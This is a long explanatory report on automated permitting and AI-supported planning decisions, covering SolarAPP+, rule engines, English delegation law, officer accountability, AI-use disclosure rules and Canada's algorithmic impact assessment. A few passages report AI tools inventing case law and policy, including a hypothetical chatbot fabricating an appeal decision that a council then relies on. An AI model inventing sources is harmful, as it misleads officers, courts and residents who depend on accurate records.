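The installer normally applies and, according to SolarAPP+'s *How is compliance checked by the portal during the permitting process?*, answers a standard set of questions about the equipment, site and installation method. The software looks up the equipment in lists kept by the California Energy Commission, calculates whether the design complies with the code, and rejects applications that contain errors or inconsistencies. None of these steps requires AI in the usual sense. A release note from August 2026 mentions an "AI Review Dashboard" that covers installers'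 licences, so there may be some AI outside the code check.

*SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2023 Data)* (Cook, Akar and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of issuing the permit. If an authority otherwise takes applications by email, by post or in person, SolarAPP+ collects the fee and issues the final permit. If the authority has its own permit software, as the City of Carlsbad in California does, the installer uploads the approved design there and pays, and that software issues the permit at once. Before the launch, the International Code Council, which publishes model building codes, described the result as a permit from the local authority, so the authority grants a permit without any of its staff having read the application.

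### The eligibility gate

Most of the limits in SolarAPP+'s *SolarAPP PV Eligibility* (2025) are facts that an installer can measure or look up. The main ones are:

| Subject | What the software accepts |
|---|---|
| Building | An existing detached house for one or two families, or a townhouse, up to three storeys; also their outbuildings |
| Position | On the roof, not on the ground or a carport |
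| Weight | Up to 4 pounds per square foot (about 20 kg per square metre), with no changes to the structure |
| Roof | No wooden shingles; no metal or nearly flat roofs where the snow load exceeds 15 pounds per square foot |
| Electrical supply | Up to 400 amps, with further limits on wiring and voltage |
| Equipment | Panels and inverters on the California list |
| Installer | Holds every licence that the authority requires |

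Within these limits, SolarAPP+ can approve systems of up to 38.4 kilowatts. Flats and mobile homes are outside them.

An array that weighs 5 pounds per square foot may be safe, but somebody has to work out whether that particular roof can carry it. An installer whose project fails the gate can still apply through the authority's traditional process, where people assess it.

Authorities can widen or narrow the eligibility rules. Since January 2025, SolarAPP+ has let them opt into permits for newly built homes. San Joaquin County's *SolarAPP+* checklist excludes homes that already have solar panels, although the platform's own list allows them. Fixed rules can also be applied without software. The City of San Marcos' *Eligibility Checklist for Expedited Residential Solar Photovoltaic Permitting* is a paper form with a limit of 10 kilowatts, and an applicant who ticks "no" anywhere must change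 the design or go through standard review.

All these checks depend on honest and accurate answers. If an installer enters the wrong roof material, the software can approve panels that the rules would not allow on the actual roof.

### Inspection after approval

The authority's staff inspect the finished system before anyone switches it on. SolarAPP+ leaves each authority's inspection process unchanged but adds a checklist for the approved design. Inspectors also check what the application can't establish, including whether the panels leave firefighters enough room on the roof, according to SolarAPP+'s *Technical FAQ*.

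City of Tucson's *Inspection History Details* contains an example from December 2025. The approval named one make of inverter, the device that converts the panels' current for household use, but the photographs the inspector reviewed showed completely different equipment, along with a battery. The inspector sent the job back, and it passed two days later with updated plans and a new checklist. The software appears to have approved the design correctly, but the installer had built something else.

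Inspection is less reliable when the software is wrong. SolarAPP+'s *How do inspections work if no plan set is submitted?* explains that the checklist gives a minimum wire size, and that any wire at least that thick complies. Wires in hot places can safely carry less current, so they may need to be thicker. SolarAPP+'s *Software Releases* records that the software left this temperature correction out of some wire calculations until September 2026. An inspector in Arizona who found a wire matching the checklist would have had little reason to fail it, even if the minimum was too low. To catch the error, the inspector would have had to redo the calculation from the electrical code.

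### What the evaluations found

Installers submitted 18,906 permits through SolarAPP+ in 2023. Cook and colleagues compared SolarAPP+ permits with ordinary ones in the authorities that could supply data. The table gives their results for projects without batteries, except for the share of slow reviews, which covers permits in general.

| Measure | SolarAPP+ | Ordinary permits |
|---|---|---|
| Median review time | 0 business days | 7 business days |
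| Reviews longer than 30 business days | Under 1% | About 13% |
| Median time from application to passed inspection | 33 business days | 47.5 business days |
| Projects that failed at least one inspection | 35% | 29% |
| The same, without Phoenix | 23% | 26% |

Review is faster because no person does it, but this accounts for only about seven of the 14.5 days saved overall. Roughly half of the saving seems to arise after the permit is issued, which is harder to explain because the software's main contribution at that stage is a checklist. Installers who choose SolarAPP+ may already be quicker than others, a possibility that Cook and colleagues acknowledge but did not control for.

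Authorities also saved an estimated 15,400 hours of staff time in 2023. This figure is the number of permits plus 2,879 revisions, multiplied by 42.5 minutes, the midpoint of the 25 to 60 minutes that authorities had given for a manual review. For 2024, *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026) reports nearly twice as many permits (37,393) but an estimated saving of only 18,400 hours, or about 30 minutes per permit, down from 49. The typical SolarAPP+ project finished 12 business days sooner than one that went through ordinary permitting.

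The inspection results depend heavily on Phoenix, which issued the most SolarAPP+ permits and was one of the few places where those projects failed more often than ordinary ones. In seven of the 11 authorities with data, the SolarAPP+ failure rate was the same as the ordinary rate or lower. The Phoenix result still matters, because a problem in a city with so many permits would affect the most homes.

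Failed inspections mostly reflect the installers' work, not bad designs approved by the software. Of the failures with a known cause, 78% involved poor installation work, and 17% involved a missing checklist or a system that didn't match its approved plan. Some of the others happened because nobody was at home. Cook and colleagues conclude that faster permits don't cause problems at inspection. Their mixed results support this reasonably well, but nobody reviewed a sample of the approvals from scratch to see how many were wrong. NREL also built the software it was evaluating.

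### Compliance checks that leave approval to staff

After the fires of January 2025, LA County (2025) launched eCheck (now called PreCheck), a tool from the Australian company Archistar, for people rebuilding their homes. A homeowner uploads drawings as a PDF, and the software compares them with zoning and building rules. For a "like-for-like" rebuild, for instance, it checks that the new house is no more than 10% taller than the old one. The homeowner can correct the drawings and resubmit them before attaching the final report to the permit application.

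County staff still review that application. LA County's *Rebuilding Together* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists structural calculations, energy documents and plumbing among the things the tool can't yet check. Gordon, writing for Archistar, says that the company's architecture and code experts also manage the process behind each report. That may be part of why a report can take up to 10 business days.

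In its slides for the same workshop, Archistar claimed that some cities allow "full automated approval by eCheck", but did not name any. The City of Austin, another customer, says the report is preliminary and that city staff make the final decision.

| System | What checks the design | Who or what issues the approval |
|---|---|---|
| SolarAPP+, used alone | Software | SolarAPP+, for the authority |
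| SolarAPP+, linked to an authority's system | Software | The authority's permit software |
| PreCheck, Los Angeles County | Software, then county staff | County staff |
| Pre-Check, Austin | Software, then city staff | City staff |

A tool that leaves approval to staff can still save much time by reducing the number of failed submissions. Sequeira reports in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* that Denver has approved a five-year contract, worth about $4.6 million, for an AI plan-review tool. The city accepts only about 37% of applications in the first round and wants to reach 80%. Council member Flor Alvidrez cast the only vote against the contract. She doubted the accuracy of AI systems, and architects had told her that AI might not be ready for complex zoning codes and unusual sites.

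Los Angeles has also removed plan review without using AI. In a pilot scheme that StateScoop describes, certain houses destroyed in the fires can be rebuilt if the designer certifies that the plans meet the code, and the city inspects the finished building. The city relies on a professional to check the plans instead of the encoded rules used in SolarAPP+.

### Turning a setback rule into code

A setback is a minimum distance between a building and the edge of its plot. Suppose a council adopts this invented rule for sheds: "A shed must stand at least 5 metres from the front boundary and at least 1 metre from every other boundary." With all distances in metres, a programmer might write:

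```
if front >= 5 and left >= 1 and right >= 1 and rear >= 1:
    issue the permit
else:
    send the case to an officer
```

A rule that a shed must be "at least 5 metres" away allows a shed exactly 5 metres away, so the code needs `>=` and not `>`. Until September 2026, SolarAPP+ had a fault of this kind and wrongly flagged some circuits that were exactly at the permitted limit. The council must also say whether to measure from the shed's wall or from the edge of its roof, because the two distances could easily differ by 20 centimetres.

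A family on a corner plot applies to build a shed. Their front door faces the High Street, and the left side of their garden runs along Mill Lane. The shed would stand 12 metres from the High Street, 1.2 metres from Mill Lane and well clear of the other boundaries. The code treats the High Street as the front and Mill Lane as an ordinary side, so it issues the permit.

The rule is written for plots with one front, so somebody had to decide which boundary counted as the front. The programmer didn't misread the rule, but this result is wrong if the council wanted to keep sheds back from the street.

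The council could count every boundary on a street as a front, although some owners would lose a lot of space. On a corner plot 8 metres wide, the strip available for a shed would shrink from 6 metres to 2, too narrow for a shed 2.4 metres wide. It could keep the existing rule and accept some sheds close to side streets. Choosing between these is a matter of policy, and the programmer shouldn't settle it by default. Until the council decides, it can add a line to the gate, ahead of the setback test:

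```
if streets_touching_plot > 1:
    send the case to an officer
```

This works only if the map shows Mill Lane and the council has decided whether a lane counts as a street. Councils could find many such gaps before launch by running the code on several hundred past applications and investigating every result that differs from the officer's decision. England's aim of near-instant decisions would be much harder to achieve for policies about "character" or "adequate daylight", because the council would first have to agree on what to measure.

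### Rule engines and language models

The shed code is a rule engine, software that applies written conditions and always gives the same answer to the same inputs. A council could instead give a language model the text of the rule and the drawings, and ask whether the shed complies. The model might identify Mill Lane as a street and flag the result, but it might also misread an ordinary plot that the code would have handled correctly.

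Suppose the council receives 2,000 shed applications a year, and 40 are for corner plots where the shed would be too close to the second street. The original code wrongly approves all 40. A language model might catch 30 of these but make mistakes on 1% of the other 1,960, or about 20. It would make about 30 errors in total, compared with the code's 40.

The code's errors would still be easier to find and correct. Once an officer notices an error on one corner plot, the council can search for other affected plots, correct the line of code and test it. The model's errors might have nothing obvious in common, so finding one wouldn't lead the council to the others. A model can also repeat an error, such as always taking "boundary" to mean the kerb, but there is no faulty line of code for the council to fix.

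Language models can also give different answers to the same input, much as Extract's draft maps sometimes varied from one run to the next. In an automatic permit service, an applicant who failed could upload the same drawing again and might get a different result. Fixing the model's settings and version may reduce this variation, but a small change to the wording of an application could still alter the answer.

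A practical compromise is to let AI read the drawing and a rule engine apply the rule. The calculation is then predictable, but the AI can still get the measurements wrong, as in the daylight test that passes an extension because the software has misplaced a window. SolarAPP+ mostly avoids this problem by having installers enter the details themselves. Installers are then responsible for reading the equipment and the site correctly, and inspectors have a specific claim to check.

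Rule engines have their own failures, and the SolarAPP+ release notes list several. An update in September 2026 fixed a fault that had rejected some acceptable solar panels. Another in October repaired a check on the devices that cut the voltage on a roof in an emergency. The software had not been correctly flagging devices rated below the higher voltage that panels produce in cold weather. An installer will probably complain about a wrongly rejected design but may never know that a device was wrongly approved. The release notes do not give the number of permits affected by either fault.

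### The planner's new tasks

Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Among 215 authorities that delayed adopting SolarAPP+, the most common reasons included conflicts with local codes and difficulty connecting the software to their permit and payment systems. The median adopter took 505 days to get from first contact to a pilot. In July 2026, the software added settings for state codes that differ from the national model codes. For a planning rule, this work includes finding the corner plots and reporting them to those with the power to change the policy.

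The planner also sets the gate. A narrow gate sends officers many simple cases, while a wide one lets the software decide cases that its rules don't properly cover. A sensible approach is to start narrow and admit another type of case once officers have handled enough cases of that type to know how they vary. Higher levels of government may limit this choice. California, for example, requires most of its cities and counties to adopt automatic solar permits. Cook and colleagues say this requirement was largely why more than 70 authorities adopted SolarAPP+ in the last months of 2023.

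Exceptions can take up a large part of officers' working day. In 32 authorities that used SolarAPP+ in 2023, 57% of solar permits still went through the ordinary process, although some of those projects may have been eligible for SolarAPP+. The cases that reach officers will tend to be harder than before, so managers shouldn't expect officers to decide as many per day. Officers also need to record why each case didn't qualify for automatic approval, because repeated exceptions of the same kind may reveal a gap in the rules.

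Auditing would be a bigger change for planners than for building inspectors. Every solar installation already gets an inspection before use, and an inspector can hold it back if something is wrong. Planning permission usually has no such final step, so a council that automated shed permits would have to create one, or accept that it might discover a bad approval only after the family had built the shed. Auditors should pick some cases at random and others because they are unusual, such as plots with two street frontages or very narrow gardens. They also need to measure the site and apply the written rule themselves, because if they used the software's own checklist, they would probably pass the shed on Mill Lane.

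## Who is accountable for an AI-supported decision

If an officer signs an AI-drafted report with the wrong daylight result, or software approves a shed too close to Mill Lane, the council is legally responsible. It can complain to the supplier, but a resident would challenge the council's decision.

### From statute to signature

In England, the Town and Country Planning Act 1990 gives local planning authorities the power to decide planning applications. Section 101 of the Local Government Act 1972 lets an authority delegate these decisions to a committee, a sub-committee, one of its officers or another authority. Because the list doesn't include software, an authority can't use this section to delegate a decision to a program, though an officer can use AI to help make one.

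The Act gives the council the power to decide on the family's two-storey extension, and the council delegates that power to the senior officer who approves the case officer's recommendation. The notice goes out in the council's name. If a neighbour challenges the permission in court, the claim is against the council, not the officer personally.

When AI prepares the file, the decision-maker must still take account of every material consideration. Suppose a neighbour writes that the floor plan shows her kitchen window in the wrong place, and the AI summary shortens her letter to "concerns about light". If the officer never learns about the window, the council may have failed to consider something it had to. Showing that the software's summaries are usually accurate would not help the council.

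A notice granting permission need not include reasons. However, under the Openness of Local Government Bodies Regulations 2014, an officer who grants permission under delegated powers must make a written record of the decision, the reasons for it and any alternatives considered and rejected.

A language model can easily write something that looks like this record. Suppose the officer approves the extension because the kitchen next door has a second window, but the reason in the model's draft is that the loss of light is within the council's guideline. If the officer leaves the draft unchanged, the file will contain a reason that nobody relied on, and a neighbour who wants to challenge the permission will prepare to argue against that reason. The officer therefore has to correct the reasoning even when the recommendation is right.

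### The delegation rules since October 2026

Each council used to choose which applications its officers could decide. Since 31 October 2026, the UK Government's *Town and Country Planning (Discharge of Local Planning Authority Functions) (England) Regulations* (2026) have determined this for nearly all councils. National park authorities and the Broads Authority are exempt.

| Application | Who decides |
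|---|---|
| House extensions and other householder applications; minor commercial schemes; up to nine homes on less than half a hectare | An officer, always |
| Larger schemes; listed building consent; permission for something already built | An officer, unless a nominated officer and a nominated councillor agree that the case is significant enough for a committee |
| Applications in which the council, a councillor or an officer has an interest | An officer, unless the same two people agree to send it to a committee |

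The family's extension could therefore go to committee in only a few situations, for instance if the house is listed and the work also needs listed building consent, or if one of the applicants works for the council.

MHCLG's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) argues that committees should concentrate on the proposals that matter most in their area and leave minor and technical ones to experienced planners. The ministry expects this to bring faster decisions, more consistency between councils, and fewer appeals in which an inspector overturns a committee's decision to go against its officers' advice.

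Thomson Snell & Passmore's *National Scheme Of Delegation Of Planning Functions* (2026), by a solicitor who has advised many planning committees, gives the ministry some support. Councillors sometimes complained to the solicitor about having to decide simple house extensions only because enough people had objected. Councils usually set the threshold at between three and eight objections.

The Local Government Association, which represents councils, supports a faster system but objects to the loss of democratic control. Its response to the draft rules, *Planning committee reform*, asked for a way to send exceptional minor cases to committee, such as those with a significant local impact or substantial public interest. It also opposed the end of "call-in", a councillor's power to have an application heard by the committee. MHCLG's *Planning committee reform* (2026) reports that many of the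 333 individuals who replied also opposed any national scheme, largely because they feared losing local oversight.

The ministry delayed the start by a month but kept the officer-only rule for minor cases. It must review the regulations by the end of October 2028. The Local Government Association wants that review in 2027 (*Review planning decision rules a year earlier to assess democratic impact*).

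The change affects few applications, because officers already made 96% of decisions. Thomson Snell & Passmore expect the committees' share to fall from about 4% to 2% or a little less. But that 4% was not a random sample, since it included house extensions to which several neighbours had objected. In those cases, the committee provided a second check of the report in public.

Neither the ministry's memorandum nor the association's response mentions AI, but the householder applications that officers must now decide are the same ones that PlanAssist handles first. Under the new rules, a council can't send one in ten of its AI-drafted reports on house extensions to committee for a decision, even if it wants to reassure residents. It could still ask a second officer to review those reports, or let councillors examine a sample afterwards.

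The regulations also forbid a council from making arrangements that limit an officer's discretion over how to decide these cases. Ministers may well have had interference by councillors in mind, but the wording also seems to stop a council from ordering officers to accept PlanAssist's recommendation.

Because an officer must determine each householder application, the rules also appear to prevent software from granting permission by itself. A council that wanted to approve garden sheds automatically would need another legal route, such as permitted development, which requires no planning application.

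### Whether signing a draft is deciding

Decision-makers may adopt reports that someone else wrote, as senior officers and councillors have long done. An officer can exercise judgement on a machine's draft in the same way, but only if the officer understands the main issues and is free to reach a different answer.

The important difference is that no planner may have worked through the evidence before an AI draft reaches the officer.

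Suppose three officers approve similar AI drafts without changing a word. Amira opens the floor plan, checks the neighbour's window and agrees with the recommendation. Ben reads the draft carefully but opens no other documents. Carl approves his after ten seconds because he has 40 more to get through.

Amira has clearly judged the application, while Ben has judged only the draft. That is good enough if the draft is accurate and complete, but he has no way of knowing whether it is. Carl has contributed little more than his authority to sign. All three files contain a well-reasoned report and an officer's approval.

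A neighbour who suspected that Carl had handled her case would find this hard to prove, since the report doesn't show how long he spent on it. If the software logs when an officer opens a draft and which sources he or she consults, the log could help her by showing that the officer spent ten seconds on a 12-page report. A council that keeps such logs should expect objectors to ask for them.

### An automated letter in Australia

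An Australian tax case concerned an official letter that nobody read before it was sent. In November 2014 the tax office told Joseph Pintarich that he owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the official handling Mr Pintarich's request typed some details into a template for bulk letters and sent the result without reading it. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, including interest, if Mr Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015. He borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office decided to cancel only a small part of the interest, which left him owing more.

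All three appeal judges read the letter as Mr Pintarich had, to mean that the payment would settle the whole debt. He still lost by two to one. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, explains that the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, thought a decision needed two elements:

1. a mental process of reaching a conclusion
2. an objective expression of that conclusion

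The letter met the second requirement. But the official had never considered whether to cancel the interest, and wrongly believed he needed a senior colleague's approval for such a large sum. In the majority's view, the tax office had made no decision in 2014, so it was free to make one in 2016.

The majority accepted that this might seem unfair and that people would be less able to rely on official letters, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise often. Justice Kerr, who dissented, replied that government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and that complex decisions made without human thought were "rapidly becoming unexceptional".

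He also argued that a person can make a decision without conscious thought, and can even make one they did not intend. He thought it artificial that the tax office could hold Mr Pintarich to the letter's payment terms while disowning what it had written about interest. The High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal.

The case doesn't bind English courts, and the tax office was using a template, not AI. It is also less relevant to hurried approvals than it might seem, because the tax official had not meant to decide anything about the interest, whereas Carl means to grant permission when he clicks "approve". He has reached a conclusion, however badly informed, so his approval would probably count as a decision even under the majority's test. The neighbour would do better to argue that Carl ignored something relevant.

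A closer comparison would be a system that emails the family an approval notice before any officer has considered the case. On the majority's reasoning, the family would not have permission, even if they had already paid a builder.

English councils may not be able to disown a notice so easily. In 2021 Swale Borough Council in Kent accidentally published several dummy decisions while staff were testing software. One was a refusal because the proposal was "whack". The council's legal advice was that the decisions were binding until a court overturned them.

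Fully automatic approvals fit the majority's test badly, because no official reaches a conclusion about the individual case. Legislation can get around this by expressly allowing computers to make decisions on an official's behalf. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 such provisions in Australian law. Data protection law can add limits when software alone makes a significant decision about someone.

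### Declaring AI use to the Planning Inspectorate

If the family appeals against a refusal, the council must send its papers to the Planning Inspectorate. Since September 2024, the Inspectorate has asked parties to declare their use of AI. It updated its guidance, *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* (2024), in February 2026 and again on 23 September 2026.

| What the Inspectorate asks for | September 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
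|---|---|---|---|
| The name of the AI tool | Yes | Yes | No |
| The date of use | Yes | No | No |
| Where AI was used | Labels within the document | A short statement | A short statement that identifies the relevant paragraphs, sections or images |
| What checks the person made | No | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility for accuracy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Original documents alongside an AI summary | No specific rule | No specific rule | Yes |

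The 2024 version defined AI too broadly. Pinnock and Polycarpou point out in *When AI meets planning* that the definition could include a spellchecker. They also describe an early attempt to apply the 2024 version, when the inspector examining a proposed hydrogen plant on Teesside asked every party about its use of AI. The interested parties all replied that they had used none, though a highways manager was unsure whether this was what the inspector was asking.

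Since February the Inspectorate has exempted routine tools such as spellcheckers and asked people to describe their checks. These descriptions are more useful than a chatbot's name, which is little help in judging whether a document is accurate. If a planner declares that she compared every quotation with its source, an inspector can look up a few and see whether they match.

Under the September update, councils that use AI to summarise documents must also send the originals. The Planning Inspectorate warns that sending summaries alone may break the regulations and could leave an inspector unaware of a material consideration that the summary omitted. With the originals, the inspector can read about the misplaced window in the neighbour's letter, even if the council's officer never read it.

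In one of the Inspectorate's model declarations, a planning agent lists several uses of AI, such as identifying relevant policies and summarising comments, then confirms that AI did not form the professional judgements on the merits. A council would find it hard to make the same statement if its software had recommended the refusal.

Haycock notes that the guidance isn't legally binding, although a party that uses AI improperly may have to pay another party's costs. On nationally significant infrastructure projects, such as the hydrogen plant, the examining authority can reject a submission if the party doesn't disclose that it used AI.

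Because approvals rarely reach the Inspectorate, a neighbour who loses daylight to an approved extension may never see a declaration.

Some Scottish bodies have their own disclosure policies. Highland Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* asks applicants to declare when AI has created or substantially changed part of their submission, so that case officers know where the material came from. The declaration does not change the weight the council gives the application. The Scottish Government's *Planning and Environmental Appeals* explains how staff handling Scottish appeals may use AI.

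### Invented policies and cases

Checking sources is necessary because AI can invent them. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a housing dispute, the claimant's lawyers cited cases that did not exist. Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, attributes them to AI. The High Court warned that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources.

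Duck, a solicitor, also reports that a barrister's tracker had recorded more than 66 confirmed or suspected cases of invented citations in British courts and tribunals by June 2026. *Ayinde* was about what one side's lawyers put before a court, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat a planning decision based on an AI draft. But the same kind of error can easily get into a planning file. According to the Local Government Association's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, some AI-written comments on applications contain fabricated policy or case law.

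Suppose a neighbour uses a chatbot to write a letter objecting to a family's house extension, and the chatbot invents an appeal decision in which an inspector refused a similar extension on the same street. The council's software summarises the letter accurately, treats the invented decision as a precedent and recommends refusal. The officer signs, and the family's refusal rests partly on a case that does not exist. An officer can prevent this by opening every precedent that affects the outcome, which should take only a few minutes for a house extension.

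### Responsibility at each level of AI

No English statute divides responsibility by the level of AI. The table below applies the ordinary rules to each level. The supplier's column lists what a council should try to secure in its contract, because it can't assume the supplier has promised it.

| Level | Supplier | Authority | Officer | Elected members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | Search results and summaries as accurate as promised | The choice of tool; access to the original documents | The important facts and the decision | The Local Plan and any case that goes to committee |
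| AI-augmented | Citations that lead to the right source; disclosure of known faults | Enough time and training for officers to check drafts | The reasons and the outcome, as if the officer had written the report | The same, plus the policy on whether AI may recommend decisions |
| AI-automated | Software that applies the rules as specified | The rules, the audits and every approval | Cases that the software refers, and any audits assigned | The limits on what software may approve |
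| AI-autonomized | Disclosure of how the system changes its rules | Everything the system does in the council's name | Only what the officer can see and stop | Whether the system should run at all |

As AI takes over more of the work, responsibility moves from the officer to the people who bought the system and set its limits. An officer who reads every draft can fairly answer for each one. If the officer instead audits 50 of 2,000 shed permits, they can answer for the quality of the audit but can't know much about the other 1,950.

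The shed on Mill Lane shows how the council and the supplier might divide the blame. The mistake was the council's, because it had never said which boundary of a corner plot counted as the front. If the council had written a clear rule and the programmer had left it out, the council could reasonably have blamed the supplier. In both cases, residents would complain to the council.

Central government, rather than individual councils, awarded the PlanAssist contract to Google Cloud, so a council that found a fault might have to rely on the ministry to get it fixed.

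### Blame and the named officer

Many people dislike holding the signing officer responsible, because officers may be blamed for faults they could not have seen. Suppose that Extract left a row of houses out of a conservation area two years ago, and a busy colleague approved the record. PlanAssist now checks one of those houses, finds no restriction and recommends approval. The officer who signs the decision may be blamed for the error, although nobody with a normal workload would have gone back to the original paper map.

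Duck describes a similar problem with viability appraisals, which estimate whether a development can make enough money to pay for things like affordable housing. He says that if a planning officer relies on an AI-drafted appraisal that contains a mistake, it is unclear under existing law who is at fault. He also cites a 2024 report by the Royal Institute of British Architects for the claim that software providers are not legally liable for inaccurate output, which leaves the professional fully exposed.

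That claim is too broad, since a council can negotiate guarantees in its contract. It is truer of the officer, who has no contract with the supplier and may have had no say in choosing the software. The officer is unlikely to be sued, because a court challenge is against the council, but may still face a disciplinary process or awkward questions at a public inquiry. Haycock notes that the Welsh appeals body has warned parties that they may be cross-examined on submissions that AI helped to prepare.

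The usual argument is that a resident needs a named decision-maker to challenge a decision. A family can appeal against a refusal because the council made it and gave reasons. Mr Pintarich had a letter with the Deputy Commissioner's name at the bottom, but he lost because the court found that nobody had decided what the letter appeared to promise. If councils could blame their software in the same way, residents would find it very hard to get a mistake corrected.

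This is a good argument for naming someone, but not for blaming that person for everything. A council can accept responsibility to the public for the whole decision and still ask, internally, who could have prevented the mistake. For the missing conservation area, that would be whoever approved the faulty record, or a manager who gave them too little time to check it.

It would help if officers recorded what they had checked themselves. A note on the family's extension might read: "I measured the neighbour's window on site. I relied on the software for the planning history." Such a note takes less than a minute to write, protects the officer if the planning history is wrong, and shows the neighbour which parts of the report no person has checked. Managers would need to read some of these notes, because officers could start pasting the same sentence into every file.

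The law may become clearer. The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law in England and Wales, published a discussion paper on AI in July 2025. The paper covers cases where nobody can easily be held responsible for harm that AI has caused. Duck reports that the Commission has since started a project on automated decisions by public bodies and recognises that current court review is poorly suited to them.

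## How planning bodies decide how much human review is needed

An officer who is responsible for an AI-drafted report needs time to check it, and few councils have enough officers to check everything closely. Many planning authorities require a person to make every decision. Canada's federal government instead scores each system and requires more human involvement as the score rises. Data protection law in Britain and the EU gives people rights when software makes an important decision about them without meaningful human involvement.

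### A person always decides

Highland Council, in the north of Scotland, allows AI to highlight key issues or summarise policies, but a planning officer always makes the decision. Under the council's policy, last updated in June 2026, officers must use their professional judgement and consider the local context. The council also regards peer review, clear records and ongoing monitoring as important.

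Leeds City Council receives about 6,000 planning applications a year and uses Xylo Core, an AI workspace, for administrative work. According to Anthony Collins, a law firm, a qualified planning officer reviews each AI decision for accuracy. The firm also reports that 67% of the council's officers say they save more than two hours a day, but gives no figure for the time they spend reviewing.

New South Wales in Australia has a similar rule for its largest projects. In *Artificial intelligence in NSW planning*, the NSW Department of Planning promises that planners will review all AI-supported outputs before using them in an assessment, and that qualified people will continue to make the decisions.

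Flat rules are easy for residents to understand, and a supplier can't argue that its product is safe enough to be exempt. But none of these authorities specifies how much checking the officer must do.

A rule that an officer always decides does not set how much time the officer must spend on the decision. Carl, who approved a draft after ten seconds, and Amira, who checked the neighbour's window, would both comply with it.

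A rule that officers review AI outputs "for accuracy" doesn't specify what evidence they should check the outputs against. An officer could compare a draft with the drawings or with the software's own summary of them, or rely only on general experience.

**Competence.** A planning officer may be very good at assessing house extensions but know little about medieval timber frames. The officer may also not know which mistakes the software tends to make.

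A council could fill these gaps without giving up the flat rule. For house extensions, it might require the officer to open the drawings, check every measurement that affects the outcome and read every objection from an adjoining home. It might also require a colleague to countersign until the officer has assessed 50 extensions without AI.

A flat rule can also miss people whose cases never reach a final decision. Blacktown City Council in Sydney has an AI assistant, DAISY, that answers more than 450 questions a week about development applications. The council told iTnews that DAISY gives only general guidance and that staff make all final decisions (*Blacktown City Council trials AI for development applications*). If DAISY wrongly told a resident that a garden room would need an expensive survey, the resident might give up the idea, and no staff member would see the case.

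A uniform rule also encourages reviewers to check every draft in the same way. Suppose a team has five hours to review 100 AI drafts. Dividing the time equally gives each draft three minutes, which is too little for a difficult case. If the team instead spends one minute on each of the 90 simplest drafts, it has 21 minutes for each of the other ten. This is better only if the team can identify the difficult cases beforehand.

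### Canada's scored tiers

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets rules for federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people and businesses. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It doesn't bind municipalities, so a Canadian city can use AI to assess a house extension without following it. But the directive's questionnaire has an open licence, so any council could adapt it.

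An algorithmic impact assessment is a questionnaire that ranks a system by possible harm and attaches safeguards to each rank. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps a department has taken to manage that risk.

| Part of the assessment | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
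| Project, such as the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| System, such as who built it and what it can do | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm, such as whether it can explain its outputs | 9 | 15 |
| Decision, meaning the kind of decision involved | 1 | 8 |
| Impact, such as effects on rights, health and income | 20 | 52 |
| Data, such as the use of personal information | 16 | 55 |
| **Total risk** | **65** | **169** |
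| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation, such as audit trails and privacy measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Total mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

The department adds up its risk points and expresses the total as a percentage of 169. If it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it deducts 15% from the risk score. The result places the system in one of four levels.

| Level | Score | Typical effects of a decision | Who can make the final decision | Experts who must review the system |
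|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system or a person | None |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | The system or a person | At least one |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | At least one |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | At least two |

Canada's directive makes a human decision compulsory from Level III. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* records that the directive was amended in June 2025. The 2023 version set the threshold at Level III, and the wording officials proposed for the amendment kept it there.

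That proposal, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), also described the reviewer's job more fully than the flat rules do. At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's decisions or recommendations for "accuracy and appropriateness" and have the power to override them. They would receive recurring training that covers the technical side of the system. Departments would also have to record complaints and overrides and use these records to find problems. For example, a planning manager could see that officers in one team had overridden 12% of drafts and those in another had overridden none, and ask why. However, the proposal did not set a minimum review time or list the evidence a reviewer must open.

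### How 55% becomes Level II

Suppose a council adapts the Canadian assessment for software that recommends decisions on house extensions. The software scores 93 of the 169 risk points, or 55%, which puts it at Level III, where an officer must make every final decision.

The council then reports enough consultation, audit trails and privacy measures to earn 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80%. This cuts the software's risk score of 55% by 15%, to 46.75%, which is in Level II. Under the Canadian rules, the software could then issue decisions without an officer. With 61 points, the council would have earned just over 79%, and the software would have stayed at Level III, where a person has to decide. A single mitigation point can make the same difference for any system with a risk score between 51% and about 59%.

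Some reduction in the risk score is reasonable, because an audit trail makes mistakes easier to find and correct. But the deduction applies to the whole score, including harms that the mitigation doesn't affect. For example, a privacy assessment doesn't help a neighbour whose kitchen has lost daylight. A council that adopted the tool could avoid this problem by setting the level of human review from the risk score alone, and using the mitigation score only to decide whether the software is ready to launch.

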